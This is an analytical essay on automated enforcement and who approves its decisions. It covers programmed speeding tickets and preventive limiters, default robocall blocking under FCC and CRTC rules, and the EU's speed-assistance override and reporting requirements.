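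The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute, and the researchers compiled realistic speed limits by hand. They gave three groups different instructions. They told the first group to implement "the letter of the law". They also wrote a detailed specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney checked for accuracy, and went through it orally with the third group.

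*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) says a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in one hour. Police stationed at most two cars along that driver's route on a given day, and often none.

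The students had exact speeds and limits, but they still had to decide what counts as an offence. Suppose a car goes 3 mph over the limit for a minute while a sensor records its speed every second. A program issues 60 tickets if it treats each reading as an offence, one if it joins consecutive readings, and none if it allows a margin of 5 mph.

Police officers usually allow a margin of 5 to 10 mph, which is practical because even with cruise control set at the limit, the test car went over it on hills. The students seem to have seen the problem once they had finished. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

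A legislature that passes a speed limit hasn't decided whether a program should issue 60 tickets or none. A programmer who makes that choice is in effect making law, perhaps without anyone noticing. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a real agency would soon hear about a program that issued 500 tickets an hour, but an error that added 10% to everyone's fines could last much longer.

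Putting a lawyer on the team doesn't reliably prevent legal errors in the code, so an approver shouldn't treat it as proof that the code is right. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that advises ordinary people. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Both kinds of team mostly produced tools that gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants didn't recognise the errors. Experienced bankruptcy lawyers might have done better than students.

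Sometimes the law itself is uncertain. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied Italy's electoral law to data from the 2022 general election, using every reading of the text that could work as an algorithm. Different readings produced different lists of elected deputies, and one matched the official result, according to a summary in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026). Parliament had approved a text that didn't fully determine who would be elected.

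Courts can't always repair such errors afterwards. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes American benefits systems that programmers had given the wrong rules, mostly by mistake or inattention. The systems cut or denied people's benefits without explanation, and the decisions were hard to challenge because there were no records showing the reasons for them.

The approver therefore has to approve both the rule and what the program does. One way to check the program is to write down the right answers for some difficult cases before programming starts, then test the program against them. For speeding, the cases could include a long hill, a faulty sign and a minute spent just above the limit. Shay and colleagues recommended that a body set standards for automated enforcement and that outsiders be able to examine the code.

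### Whether to make rule-breaking impossible

Even a program that matches the law exactly raises the problem of perfect enforcement, which means using technology to act on every violation. This can mean punishing people afterwards or preventing the violation. Michael Rich, in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), calls the preventive kind "impossibility structures". The main example is a device that stops a car from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol.

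Rich considers drunk driving the easiest case for prevention. The crime requires a machine, the law defines it by a measurement, and the harm is severe. Speeding, running red lights and not wearing a seat belt could come next. Jonathan Zittrain argued in 2008 that few people would tolerate a murder if a design could prevent it.

There is good evidence that consistent enforcement changes behaviour. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2020) used speed-camera records covering more than a million cars over several years. After drivers were ticketed, their speeding rate fell by a third and re-offending fell by 70%, while higher fines had only a limited additional effect. *Speeding into the Future* cites a study of Montgomery County, Maryland, where drivers were 62% less likely to exceed the limit by more than 10 mph on roads with cameras. These results support reliable punishment, but they don't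 show that prevention is necessary, because drivers in both studies could still speed.

Machines may also be fairer than police officers. Hartzog and colleagues oppose perfect enforcement, but they take seriously Elizabeth Joh's argument that officers' discretion lets them act on racial stereotypes. Officers also use traffic stops as a pretext to look for other crimes, and cameras would make many of those stops unnecessary. Cameras can do much of the enforcement. In 2013, Washington, D.C. issued more than 580,000 speeding tickets by camera, while police officers issued about 80,000.

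Emergencies are probably the strongest argument on the other side. Many legal systems excuse a person who breaks a law to avoid a more serious harm, such as a driver who speeds to get someone to a hospital. A driver who gets an automatic ticket can still explain this to a court, but if the car prevents speeding, the passenger may die before a court could consider the emergency. Hartzog told the 2013 conference that perfect prevention is even more problematic than perfect enforcement, and in emergencies that seems clearly right.

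Rules and data can also be bad. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a repair crew that forgets to take down an electronic construction sign, so an automated car crawls along a freeway at 15 mph. They also argue that legislatures wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would be expensive and therefore incomplete. If a legislature set a limit of 60 mph expecting police to ignore anyone driving below 65, a machine that enforces 60 is stricter than the legislature intended.

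The argument from discretion is more mixed. To show the value of human review, Hartzog and colleagues cite a police officer in Modesto, California, who rejected about 20% of the red-light camera cases he reviewed. His reasons included blurred photos, drivers he couldn't identify and vehicles that hid the line. Those are doubts about the evidence, and a better camera would remove some of them. Officers can use discretion unfairly when they exercise a different power, which is to forgive a driver who clearly ran the light.

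Hartzog and colleagues argue that a society needs room for people to break laws they think unjust, as Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King did. They add that people who can't disobey aren't choosing to obey. The argument is strong against systems that could stop people from meeting, publishing or sending messages, but much weaker against those that enforce speed limits, since hardly anyone speeds in order to change the law and speeding endangers people who aren't part of the protest.

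Hartzog and colleagues propose that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep inefficiency and human judgement at another. If cameras find the violations, people should review them, and if a machine imposes the penalty, people should hear the appeals. An Iowa City ordinance went further, allowing automatic traffic enforcement only if an officer was present, saw the violation and issued the ticket in person.

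Human review is worth keeping, but inefficient enforcement is a poor way to be lenient, because it spares whoever happens not to meet a police officer. A published margin of tolerance treats drivers more equally. Hartzog and colleagues prefer not to fix principles of forgiveness in advance, since nobody can foresee every case, but a system can have a fixed margin for ordinary cases and a person who handles the rest. Margins already exist, and the public may not know about them. The Manteca Bulletin's *17,138 red light runners in 486 days*, a column in a California newspaper, mentions that the threshold for the town's cameras had been loosened for drivers who roll slowly through a right turn on red. That may well be sensible, but it is a decision about what the law permits, and the town's residents should be able to find out who made it.

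In *AI and Microdirectives*, Schneier and Penney (2023) would restrict personalised automatic enforcement to areas such as "benign government administration", where fundamental rights aren't at risk. But administration can look benign until it fails. Escher and colleagues note that people have died waiting for officials to restore health care that an automated system had cut off. A better guide is what a person would lose before somebody could correct a mistake.

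By that standard, prevention without an override needs a very strong justification. It is easier to defend for one person after a hearing, as with a court-ordered speed limiter, than for every driver in a country. For everyone else, a limiter that the driver can override by pressing harder on the accelerator would still prevent absent-minded speeding, and it would let the driver with a bleeding passenger speed. It would also let people speed because they want to go fast, but they could be ticketed afterwards.

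## Blocking calls by default and letting people opt out

When a credit union notices a suspicious card payment, its automated system may phone the customer with a warning. A call filter can wrongly flag these warnings as scams because many short calls come from one toll-free number. Commsrisk's *Plenty of Call Blocking Apps, but Few Inter-Telco Calls Authenticated by STIR/SHAKEN*, which quotes at length from an FCC report of June 2020, includes a complaint of this kind from a credit union, which calculated that two phone companies had blocked more than 100,000 of its calls in three months of 2019.

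### The path of a call

The credit union's phone company handles the call first and, under a set of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN, attaches a digital signature to vouch for the number on the caller display. Companies further along the call's route check the signature, and according to a 2026 FCC document, software uses the result to help decide which calls to block or label. The recipient has no control over this and doesn't need any, because a signature alone doesn't block a call. It also can't show that a call is wanted, because a scammer can call from a number legitimately assigned to them.

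Companies along the path can also check the calling number against a do-not-originate list, which contains numbers that should never make calls. Some are invalid or unused, and others belong to organisations that use them only to receive calls. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) requires every American phone company in the path to use such a list to block calls, but sets no starting date. This is the least controversial kind of blocking, and companies don't have to tell the caller or the recipient about it.

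The credit union's number passes that test. The riskier stage is the statistical analysis by the customer's phone company, which often hires a specialist such as Hiya, First Orion or TNS. The FCC's examples of suspicious signs include large bursts of calls, a short average call length, numbers dialled in sequence and many complaints about a line. The phone company and its contractor choose how to weigh these signs and how suspicious a call must look before they act.

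They can label the call, send it to voicemail or stop it completely. The recipient usually sees no trace of a stopped call. According to the National Law Review, the FCC counts both sending a call straight to voicemail and screening it with a recorded voice as blocking.

If the credit union's call gets through the network, the phone can still intercept it. Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* describes three settings for numbers that aren't in the user's contacts: the phone can ring normally, ask the caller for a reason, or silence the call.

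| Function | Effect on the call | Who turns it on | What the recipient can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company's label | Warns, and the phone rings | Phone company or customer | The label |
| Phone company's default block | Rejects the call or sends it to voicemail | Phone company | Perhaps a voicemail |
| iPhone, Ask Reason for Calling | Answers, and asks the caller's reason before ringing | User | The caller's answer |
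| iPhone, Silence | Silences every unsaved number | User | A voicemail, if the caller leaves one |
| iPhone, spam filter | Silences suspected spam | User | A separate spam list |

Another iPhone filter only sorts missed calls and voicemails from unknown numbers into their own list. Engadget's *How to use call screening on an iPhone* confirms that users have to switch call screening on themselves. Call Screen on Google's Pixel phones can also decline suspected spam. Android phones come from many manufacturers, so owners need to check their own phone's settings to see what it does by default.

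Apple advises people to save important numbers, such as a child's school and a doctor's office, so that their calls aren't screened. That works if the school always calls from the same number. Apple also turns screening off for 24 hours after the user calls emergency services, presumably so that a dispatcher can call back.

A user who chooses to screen calls still needs to know which ones they missed. In *PSA*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a user who tested a pre-release version of iOS 26.1 reported that screened calls often left no missed-call notification. Without one, users might not find out that the feature had wrongly screened a call. One person's tests of unfinished software are weak evidence of how common the fault was.

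### What American rules allow

Until 2019, many phone companies offered blocking only to customers who asked for it. American law requires phone companies to connect calls, so they weren't sure they could block any by default. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2019) ruled that blocking calls by default is generally a "just and reasonable" practice if customers can opt out, and it encouraged companies to enrol existing customers as well as new ones.

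Companies have to tell customers enough to make an informed choice. The FCC expects them to explain in plain language how the program decides what to block, that it may block wanted calls, and how to opt out. It was stricter about programs that let through only the numbers in a customer's contact list. Those need the customer's informed consent in advance, partly because the phone company may get a copy of the list.

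The ruling covers "unwanted" calls, a much wider class than illegal ones. JD Supra, which publishes lawyers' commentary, reports that Commissioner Michael O'Rielly called the term "vague and subjective". A reminder about an unpaid bill can be legal and unwelcome but still important to the person who gets it, and the ruling lets the phone company decide how to treat it.

A year later the FCC (2020) protected companies from liability under communications law when they block wanted calls by mistake. The current conditions are in section 64.1200(k) of Title 47 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations:

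- The company uses "reasonable analytics" to identify unwanted calls, and these take caller authentication into account where it is available.
- Customers can opt out and have enough information to decide.
- The company applies the analysis without discriminating between callers or favouring its own business.
- Customers pay no separate charge for blocking, and callers can dispute a block free of charge.

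None of these conditions sets a maximum error rate, so a company could meet them all and still block more wanted calls than its customers would accept. The protection also reduces what a mistake costs the company, which under the expected-value rule gives it a reason to block calls when it is less sure they are unwanted. AT&T made a similar point beforehand. *Robocall blocking report reply comments*, a summary by the telecoms software company TransNexus, reports AT&T's view that suitable protection would let it target illegal calls "more aggressively".

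A company may block a pattern of calls that is "highly likely to be illegal" without letting customers opt out, and it keeps the same protection from liability. In return, it must decide that the pattern is probably illegal before it starts blocking, have people oversee the blocking, and stop once it knows that the calls are likely lawful. It must tell customers that it does this kind of blocking, but it doesn't have to notify them of each blocked call.

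Phone companies may never use these powers to block a call to 911, the American emergency number, and they must make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid blocking calls from 911 centres and government emergency numbers. The National Law Review's account of the FCC's 2019 proposals also mentions emergency calls from schools, but the current blocking rule names neither schools nor hospitals. A hospital's call about urgent test results therefore goes through the same analysis as a sales call.

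### How a blocked caller finds out

Since March 25, 2026, the FCC has required phone companies that use analytics to block a call on an internet-based network to send back a code called 603+. It contains the words "Network Blocked" and contact details for disputing the block. Before that, companies could send a code that read only "Decline", so callers couldn't tell whether a person or a filter had refused the call. TCN, a calling company, told the FCC that diagnosing a single wrong block took 10 to 20 hours of work.

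The new code should help businesses that make many calls, if they reprogram their equipment to read it. It probably does less for a person calling from home, who doesn't see network codes. Older networks can't carry all the new information, so the contact details may get lost. AT&T's approach is easier for a person to use because it plays blocked callers a recorded message with a toll-free number.

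A caller who wants to dispute a block can use the contact point that every blocking company must publish on its website. The FCC requires a status update within 24 hours. If the claim is credible and the company agrees that it made a mistake, it must promptly stop blocking the number. Callers who complain in good faith pay nothing, whereas in 2020 one phone company's blocking contractor asked for $500 a month to remove labels and blocks.

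The company that blocked a call also decides whether the block was a mistake. After AT&T introduced its recorded message, it received complaints about roughly 30 numbers and rejected 27 of them. AT&T may well have been right, since scammers can complain too, but no independent party checked. A caller whose complaint is rejected can petition the FCC to review the whole blocking program, which is a slow remedy when the blocked call was a fraud warning. The rule provides no compensation.

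People can ask their phone company for a list of the calls to their number that an opt-in or opt-out program blocked in the previous 28 days, and the company has three business days to provide it. But people rarely ask about calls they don't know about, and the thief may have emptied the account by the time the list arrives. The list doesn't have to include calls that the company blocked, with no opt-out, as highly likely to be illegal.

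### Canada's approval of one company's system

Under Canadian law, by contrast, a carrier can't block calls unless the telecoms regulator, the CRTC, approves. Bell Canada asked for permission to use an AI system that looks for anomalies in call traffic. Bell reviews each anomaly and, if it confirms fraud, blocks related calls across its network. The CRTC (2020) allowed a 90-day trial after hearing from other phone companies, academics and members of the public, most of whom objected.

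Canadians didn't opt in to this system and can't opt out. Bell argued that an opt-in was technically impossible because it often can't tell which company serves the person receiving a call, and the regulator accepted this. Calls that only passed through Bell's network between other companies' customers made up 38% of the blocked calls, according to the CRTC (2021) decision that made the system permanent. Bell had no plans to tell its own customers about the system, because it saw no benefit in doing so.

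The CRTC's conditions are more specific than the American ones. Cloud Communications Alliance's *Bell Canada* lists annual reports on the number of blocked calls, notice to the regulator when Bell changes the AI system, a complaints process, and a ban on using the call data for anything else. The CRTC knows whose system it approved and roughly how it works, but the public knows much less because Bell kept many details confidential to keep scammers from using them.

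MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology site, reports that Bell blocked more than 1.1 billion calls between July 2020 and October 2021 and found no wanted calls among them. It is hard to believe that Bell made no mistakes. If only one block in 100,000 had been wrong, Bell would have stopped 11,000 legitimate calls. Fenwick McKelvey and Reza Rajabiun, two researchers who opposed the application, argued that Bell probably found none because the complaints process was cumbersome. A wrongly blocked caller hears a busy tone, and most people would assume that the line was busy. Callers who use another phone company hear the tone only when their call happens to pass through Bell.

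### How often filters block wanted calls

The American figures come mainly from companies that block calls and companies whose calls they block. Commsrisk quotes these estimates from the FCC's 2020 report:

| Source | Interest | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Blocks calls | Far less than 1% wrongly blocked |
| TNS | Analyses calls for phone companies | 0.2% of the calls it rated, based on customer feedback |
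| Nomorobo | Sells call blocking | 0.21% for landlines in January 2020, and 0.03% to 0.18% during 2019 |
| ACA International | Represents debt collectors | 21% of lawful calls blocked, from a survey by an outside firm |
| Encore | Collects debts | 45% of calling numbers labelled as high or severe risk, although the callers had consent |

Part of the gap comes from dividing by different totals. Suppose a filter analyses 10,000 calls, 8,000 of them wanted, and blocks 1,000, including 20 wanted ones. Those 20 mistakes are 0.2% of all calls, 0.25% of wanted calls and 2% of blocked calls. TransNexus' *FCC issues staff report on robocall blocking tools* describes the industry's estimates as a share of all analysed calls, while another commentary on JD Supra describes them as a share of blocked calls. In the example, those two shares differ by a factor of ten.

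An average also doesn't show how mistakes cluster. If a filter misjudges a credit union's number, it may stop nearly every fraud warning from that number for days, while other callers notice nothing.

The two sides don't agree on what a mistake is, either. Debt collectors count a blocked call as an error if the call was lawful, but the person who owes the money may be glad that the phone didn't ring. The FCC made a similar point about the ACA survey, noting that customers may have chosen the blocking. The industry's method, which relies on customer feedback, has the opposite bias. It misses most of the wanted calls that are blocked without notice, because customers can't report calls they don't know they missed.

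There is no good figure for how often American phone companies block wanted calls. The 0.2% estimates are probably too low, and the 21% figure is probably too high as a measure of calls people wanted, but the two differ by a factor of about 100. An independent body could narrow the range by asking a random sample of customers about their recently blocked calls. Even a low rate would matter, because Hiya alone reported blocking nearly 800 million calls. If 0.2% of those were mistakes, it blocked about 1.6 million wanted calls.

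### The case for switching it on for everyone

The FCC's main argument for blocking by default is that people who would like protection don't get around to signing up, and persuading them costs money, especially for small phone companies. Pillsbury's *In Battle Against Robocalls FCC Opens the Door*, a law firm's commentary, says that the "vast majority" of customers hadn't signed up when blocking was opt-in. The problem persists, and WBAP's *Illegal Robocalls Still Hit Billions A Year* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FCC was still publishing instructions for turning on blocking tools on iPhones, Android phones and the three largest mobile networks.

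The harm from doing nothing is also large. Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, according to *Robocalls* (2026), a study of spam and fraud in international calls. In 2023 they reported $850 million, with a median loss of $1,480. A person who loses that much because they never found a setting has a fair complaint against an opt-in system.

The default's effect is less clear. Unwanted robocalls fell by about 30% in the first half of 2020 compared with a year earlier, but the pandemic started in those months and may have closed many call centres. Scam and telemarketing calls rose by 15.6% in 2025, though the trend might have been worse without blocking. The FCC's 2020 report also didn't include the number of customers using the tools, so it can't be used to measure how far defaults had raised participation.

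Calls from hospitals and schools perhaps have the strongest claim to get through, but the complaints Commsrisk quotes come from debt collectors, credit unions and RTI, a research institute concerned about calls from the government and its contractors. The FCC replied to such callers that people who want their calls can opt out of blocking. That is a poor answer for a credit union's customer, who would have to let in every suspected scam to receive one fraud warning and doesn't know there is a warning to receive.

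The FCC's better reply is that blocking helps honest callers as a group, because people answer their phones more often when fewer calls are scams. This is plausible, and the credit union could even reach more customers overall. But a higher answer rate doesn't help a caller whose number the filter wrongly blocks, so the argument justifies blocking only if callers can dispute a block quickly and easily.

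### Who approved the block

The FCC approved default blocking as a practice, and the phone company approved its use on this customer's line. The company and its contractor also set the threshold that caught the credit union's call. The customer approved the blocking only if they knowingly stayed in the program. The FCC's own argument about inertia is a reason not to treat other customers' silence as consent. If inertia keeps people who want blocking from signing up, it also keeps people who don't want it from opting out.

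An iPhone user who chooses to silence unknown callers has approved missing their calls, at least in general terms. In Canada, the CRTC approved the blocking, and customers had no part in the decision. The CRTC's approval was in one way more careful than the iPhone user's, because it examined a particular system and heard objections first. American customers have more control than Canadian customers, but only after they find out that the blocking exists.

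The credit union had no say in any of these arrangements, so it depended on the regulator to protect its interests. The FCC gave callers a notice and a free way to complain, but it let phone companies decide how many wanted calls they could block and didn't require them to measure the number. A regulator that approves blocking for people who haven't agreed to it should at least require companies to report that number.

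## Designing an override for speed limits in European cars

European carmakers must report how often drivers reject their cars' help with the speed limit, whereas American phone companies don't have to report how many wanted calls they block. The European Commission's regulation on intelligent speed assistance requires the reports and specifies how a driver can overrule the system or switch it off. EU law requires the system in every new car, whether or not the buyer wants it, so these controls are the main say a driver has over it. How much a driver needs them depends on how often the car gets the limit wrong.

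### How a car works out the limit

A camera reads road signs, satellite positioning locates the car on a digital map of speed limits, and software combines the two. According to newmobility.news' *Could satellite speed control become EU's next road-safety battle?* (2026), positioning can put a car on the wrong one of two parallel roads, and a camera can miss a sign or read one for an exit lane. Limits also change with roadworks and school hours, and a stored map may not include these changes.

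The regulation requires cars to pass performance tests but lets manufacturers choose the method. In one test, which imitates temporary limits at roadworks, the car passes at least three signs that aren't in its map and has to display each new limit within two seconds. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a stored map alone.

Where the national speed limit depends on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer, the system can assume the most common conditions. If it can't determine a limit, it has to show this on the display, with a question mark next to any limit that is only an assumption. It has to warn the driver only when the limit is known.

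Manufacturers have to keep the system up to standard for 14 years but have to provide free map updates for only seven. After that they can charge a reasonable fee, so the owner of a ten-year-old car who doesn't pay may see wrong speed limits more often.

### A warning or a limiter

The manufacturer can choose one of three kinds of warning or make the car control the speed. Suppose a driver holds a steady 60 km/h where the limit is 50 and ignores the car.

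| What the manufacturer installs | When it must start | How long it lasts if the driver doesn't slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light and a sound | Light within 1.5 seconds, sound after 4 | Sound for 3 to 5 seconds |
| Flashing light and a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal | Light within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 4 | Pedal for 10 to 12 seconds |
| Stiffer accelerator pedal alone | Within 1.5 seconds | 15 to 20 seconds |
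| Speed control | Within 1.5 seconds | Until the driver overrides it or switches it off |

The sound is delayed by 4 seconds because the driver is 20% over the limit. The delay would be 3 seconds at 30% over and 6 seconds just above the limit. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 67 metres before the sound begins and 150 metres by the time the sound has to stop. The light keeps flashing for at least 5 more seconds. After that, the driver can stay at 60 km/h without further warning until the limit drops, or until they slow down and then speed again. The regulation caps the length of the warnings "in order to minimise driver annoyance".

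Speed control can work much faster. The regulation lets the car slow down by up to 3 metres per second every second, which would take it from 60 to 50 km/h in just under a second. The car could be back at 50 before the sound in the first row began, though a car that only cuts its engine power will take longer.

Either choice satisfies the law, so the manufacturer decides whether a car acts or only warns. Some supporters of speed assistance were disappointed. In an article about lobbying over vehicle safety rules, Jost (2022) warned that the system might not bring the benefits people had hoped for.

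### The override, clause by clause

A driver must be able to override speed control with a "positive action", such as pressing the accelerator harder or deeper. Manufacturers can't make flooring the pedal the only way to do this. This is sensible, because a driver who had to floor the pedal to correct a wrong limit would probably accelerate far more than they wanted. Drivers can still choose a stricter setting in which only flooring the pedal works.

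After an override, the limiter stays off until one of four things happens:

- The car's speed falls to the limit or below.
- The driver takes their foot completely off the accelerator for more than six seconds.
- The driver or the vehicle applies an endurance brake, a device found mainly on heavy vehicles that slows them without the ordinary brakes.
- A lower limit begins.

If the limiter resumes because of the pedal or the endurance brake, the vehicle may not slow down abruptly.

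These rules suit a driver who speeds briefly, for example to finish overtaking, because the limiter comes back automatically. They work less well when the car has misread a sign. Suppose a car on a 50 km/h road reads a 30 sign meant for an exit lane. The driver presses the accelerator harder and returns to 50. At the next red light the speed falls below 30, so the limiter resumes, and the driver has to override it after every stop until the car picks up the right limit. The driver can overrule each intervention, but the clause doesn't give them a way to reject the limit itself. A button that dismissed the displayed limit until the next sign would fix this.

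A driver who gets tired of overriding can switch off the whole system, or keep the limit display and switch off only the warning or the speed control. The manufacturer can also choose to offer a mute button for a single warning, or a setting that keeps the flashing light without the sound. Switching the system back on must not take more steps than switching it off, and a light must stay on while the whole system is off.

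Speed assistance must switch back on each time the driver starts the car, so drivers who don't want it have to opt out on every journey. The manufacturer can make it switch back on only if the driver's door has been opened, so that restarting the car in a traffic jam doesn't undo the driver's choice. The reset protects people who switch the system off once in annoyance and would never get around to switching it on again. But a driver whose car misreads the same sign every morning has to switch it off every morning, so the rule is reasonable only if such errors are rare.

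### How the approval test shapes the car

The road test for approval normally covers 400 km, partly in the dark, and its 90% pass mark counts distance.

Thatcham Research, the British motor insurance industry's research centre, also counted how often cars got the speed limit right when it changed. Its team spent more than three weeks driving three cars for just over 4,500 miles, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

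| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The two scores differ because a car that misses a limit change may have the wrong limit for only a short distance. Suppose a 100 km route has ten limit changes, and the car misses one of them for 2 km. It has the right limit for 98 km, which is 98% by distance, but it gets only nine of the ten changes right, which is 90% by limit change.

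In an extreme case, a car that recognised all ten changes 1 km late would score 90% by distance and zero by limit change. The separate test with unmapped signs should catch a car that slow. But a manufacturer can raise its distance score far more by getting long stretches of motorway right than by getting a short zone outside a school right.

The short zone may matter more. A pedestrian has a 90% chance of surviving being hit at 30 km/h but a 20% chance at 50 km/h, according to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the EU Road Safety Policy Framework* (2026). But if a car misses a change from 50 to 30 km/h and has the wrong limit for 300 metres, its distance score on a 400 km test falls by less than 0.1 percentage points.

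Neither score measures how large the errors are. The BMW made the fewest errors, but Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that they were much larger than the Tesla's, which were usually 10 mph too high or too low. All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, including 5 mph and 100 mph. If a car's cruise control follows the displayed limit, such an error can make the car brake or accelerate hard.

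Thatcham tested only three cars, although it says their systems represent about 10% of those in new cars. It also seems to have driven them in Britain, where the EU's performance requirements don't apply. Hynd (2025), the chief scientist of TRL, which helped the Commission develop the rules, notes in the presentation *General Safety Regulation* that systems don't have to infer limits from street lighting. Many British roads use street lighting to indicate a 30 mph limit, so the cars might do better in France or Germany.

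Even so, there is a strong case for counting limit changes, because that is when a driver most needs the car to be right. Al-Ani suggests requiring cars to get at least 90% of limit changes right, a standard that only the BMW would have met, and only just. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their safety ratings, is also moving towards road tests. According to Autocar, Euro NCAP will drive each car about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries. These tests could put commercial pressure on manufacturers before the law changes.

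The regulation also sets the same accuracy standard for a car that beeps as for one that cuts its power, although a wrong beep does less harm. Suppose slowing down for a wrong limit does nine times as much harm as slowing down for a right one does good. By the expected-value rule, the car should then slow down only if the limit is more than 90% likely to be right. If the driver can cancel the mistake at once by pressing the accelerator harder, the harm might only equal the benefit, and the threshold would fall to 50%. A limiter without an easy override would therefore need a much stricter accuracy test.

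### What carmakers record and report

Al-Ani blames poor accuracy for drivers turning speed assistance off. That is plausible, but Thatcham measured how accurate the systems were, not how many drivers switched them off or why.

The European Commission should know more. Its regulation makes manufacturers report three things to the authorities that approve their cars:

- how much of the time or distance people drive with the system on and with it off
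- how much they drive while observing the displayed limit and while overriding it
- how long the system stays on, on average, before a driver switches it off

Manufacturers have to report the first figure separately for the sound, the vibrating pedal, the stiffer pedal and speed control. These separate figures could show whether drivers tolerate speed control better than the sound. The authorities had to combine the figures and send them to the Commission in July 2024, and then at least every six months for two years.

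In its 2026 report on road safety, the European Commission writes that driver acceptance is key to the success of driver assistance, but the passage doesn't give the rates at which drivers override the systems or switch them off. The Commission should publish these rates by manufacturer and type of system.

Override rates are hard to interpret because they include both drivers who are correcting the car and drivers who want to speed. If most drivers override the limit on the same stretch of road, the car has probably misread the limit, but an overall rate doesn't show where the overrides happened.

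Collecting the locations of overrides would be more useful but riskier. The regulation bars the system from continuously recording driving, and from keeping or sending data about specific incidents of speeding, beyond what it needs to function or what other EU vehicle rules require, such as those for the event data recorder, which stores data from around the time of a crash. This restriction protects the override, because a driver who expected a fine for each press of the pedal might not press it even when the car had the wrong limit. Anonymous counts of overrides on each stretch of road would probably reveal most wrong limits without making drivers afraid to override.

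### Speed, crashes and what drivers accept

Excessive or inappropriate speed plays a part in around 30% of fatal crashes in the EU, so a system that reliably reduced it could save many lives. The main official forecast, reported by Hynd, is that the EU's 2019 package of vehicle safety measures should prevent 24,794 deaths and 140,740 serious injuries across the EU and the UK between 2021 and 2037. That total doesn't show how much speed assistance contributes, because the package also includes automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. The forecast is also based on a system that drivers can override and switch off for the rest of a journey, so it isn't evidence for a stricter one.

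Experience with stronger limiters comes mostly from fleets. London tested speed assistance on buses years ago, using mapped limits, and newmobility.news reports that it mostly kept them within the limit. New York City has gone further with its municipal vehicles, which can't accelerate once they reach the limit. The limiter doesn't apply the brakes, and the driver can override it briefly in an emergency.

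These examples show that a limiter can work on real streets, but they don't show how private drivers would react. A bus company owns its buses, can tell its drivers how to use them, and can check the map for its fixed routes. The article gives no crash figures for either fleet. A better test would randomly give similar private drivers a warning, a limiter they could override, or one they couldn't, then compare their speeds on the same roads. Comparing crashes would take far more drivers, because crashes are rare.

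A limiter also has to be better than alternatives such as average-speed cameras. In 2024, only 52% of traffic kept to the new daytime limit of 100 km/h on Dutch motorways where the limit used to be 130, compared with 80% on 100 km/h motorways with average-speed cameras. The roads may differ in other ways, but the gap fits earlier evidence on speed cameras.

Drivers seem to prefer to keep control of their speed. Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri (2025), in *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology*, surveyed 286 licensed drivers in California. Most accepted that the technology could make roads safer, but many worried about its reliability, the privacy of their data and losing autonomy. They strongly preferred systems that advise the driver or allow an override over systems that take full control. California doesn't require speed assistance, so many respondents were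 probably judging a technology they had never used.

The researchers also searched American records of vehicle complaints and recalls, and found more than 100,000 complaints about related problems. That number is weak evidence about speed assistance, because the search included unintended acceleration and throttle failures, which also happen in cars without it.

### What the Commission is considering for 2030

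In July 2026, several news outlets reported that the Commission wanted new cars to keep to the speed limit automatically from 2030. Their accounts differ on the override:

- Nordisk Bil wrote that the car would stay at the limit "whether the driver likes it or not".
- Hughes (2026), in *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit*, also described cars that would obey the limit regardless of the driver's commands.
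- IamExpat's *Could the EU automatically slow down your car by 2030?*, citing the Dutch outlet AD, described software that would restrict engine power but let the driver go faster temporarily in an emergency.

The European Commission has committed to much less. In its February 2026 road safety report, it promised to evaluate the safety measures in its vehicle regulation in 2027, work towards faster deployment of advanced safety systems, support the transition to connected and automated vehicles, and give national governments guidance on managing speed. None of these commitments includes a compulsory limiter or a 2030 deadline for one. InsideEVs' *The EU Wants To Use Satellites* reports that the EU has no official plan to require satellite-enforced limits, and newmobility.news calls the limiter an exploratory idea.

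The press has made similar claims before. The Truth About Cars' *EU Pushes Back Against British Government & Media* (2013) reports the Commission's complaint that a British newspaper had described a plan for compulsory limiters after officials repeatedly told it that none was proposed or planned. In the 2020–21 session of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer), the government had to explain that the new EU rules didn't require a system that physically limits speed.

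These denials were accurate, but they didn't reliably predict later policy. In 2019, six years after the Commission said that no proposal was on the way, the EU passed a law requiring speed assistance that drivers can override. The schedule is probably a better reason to doubt the 2030 date. The 2019 law didn't reach all new cars until 2024. If legislators wait for the 2027 evaluation and then give manufacturers another five years, a stronger limiter wouldn't be in every new car until 2032 at the earliest.

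### Whether a stronger limiter would be better

Many organisations that want safer cars support the existing requirements and would like to improve them. ETSC (2026) welcomed the planned evaluation and the guidance on speed. In *Mehr Sicherheit durch intelligente Fahrerassistenzsysteme*, ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, also supports compulsory driver assistance but sees room for improvement.

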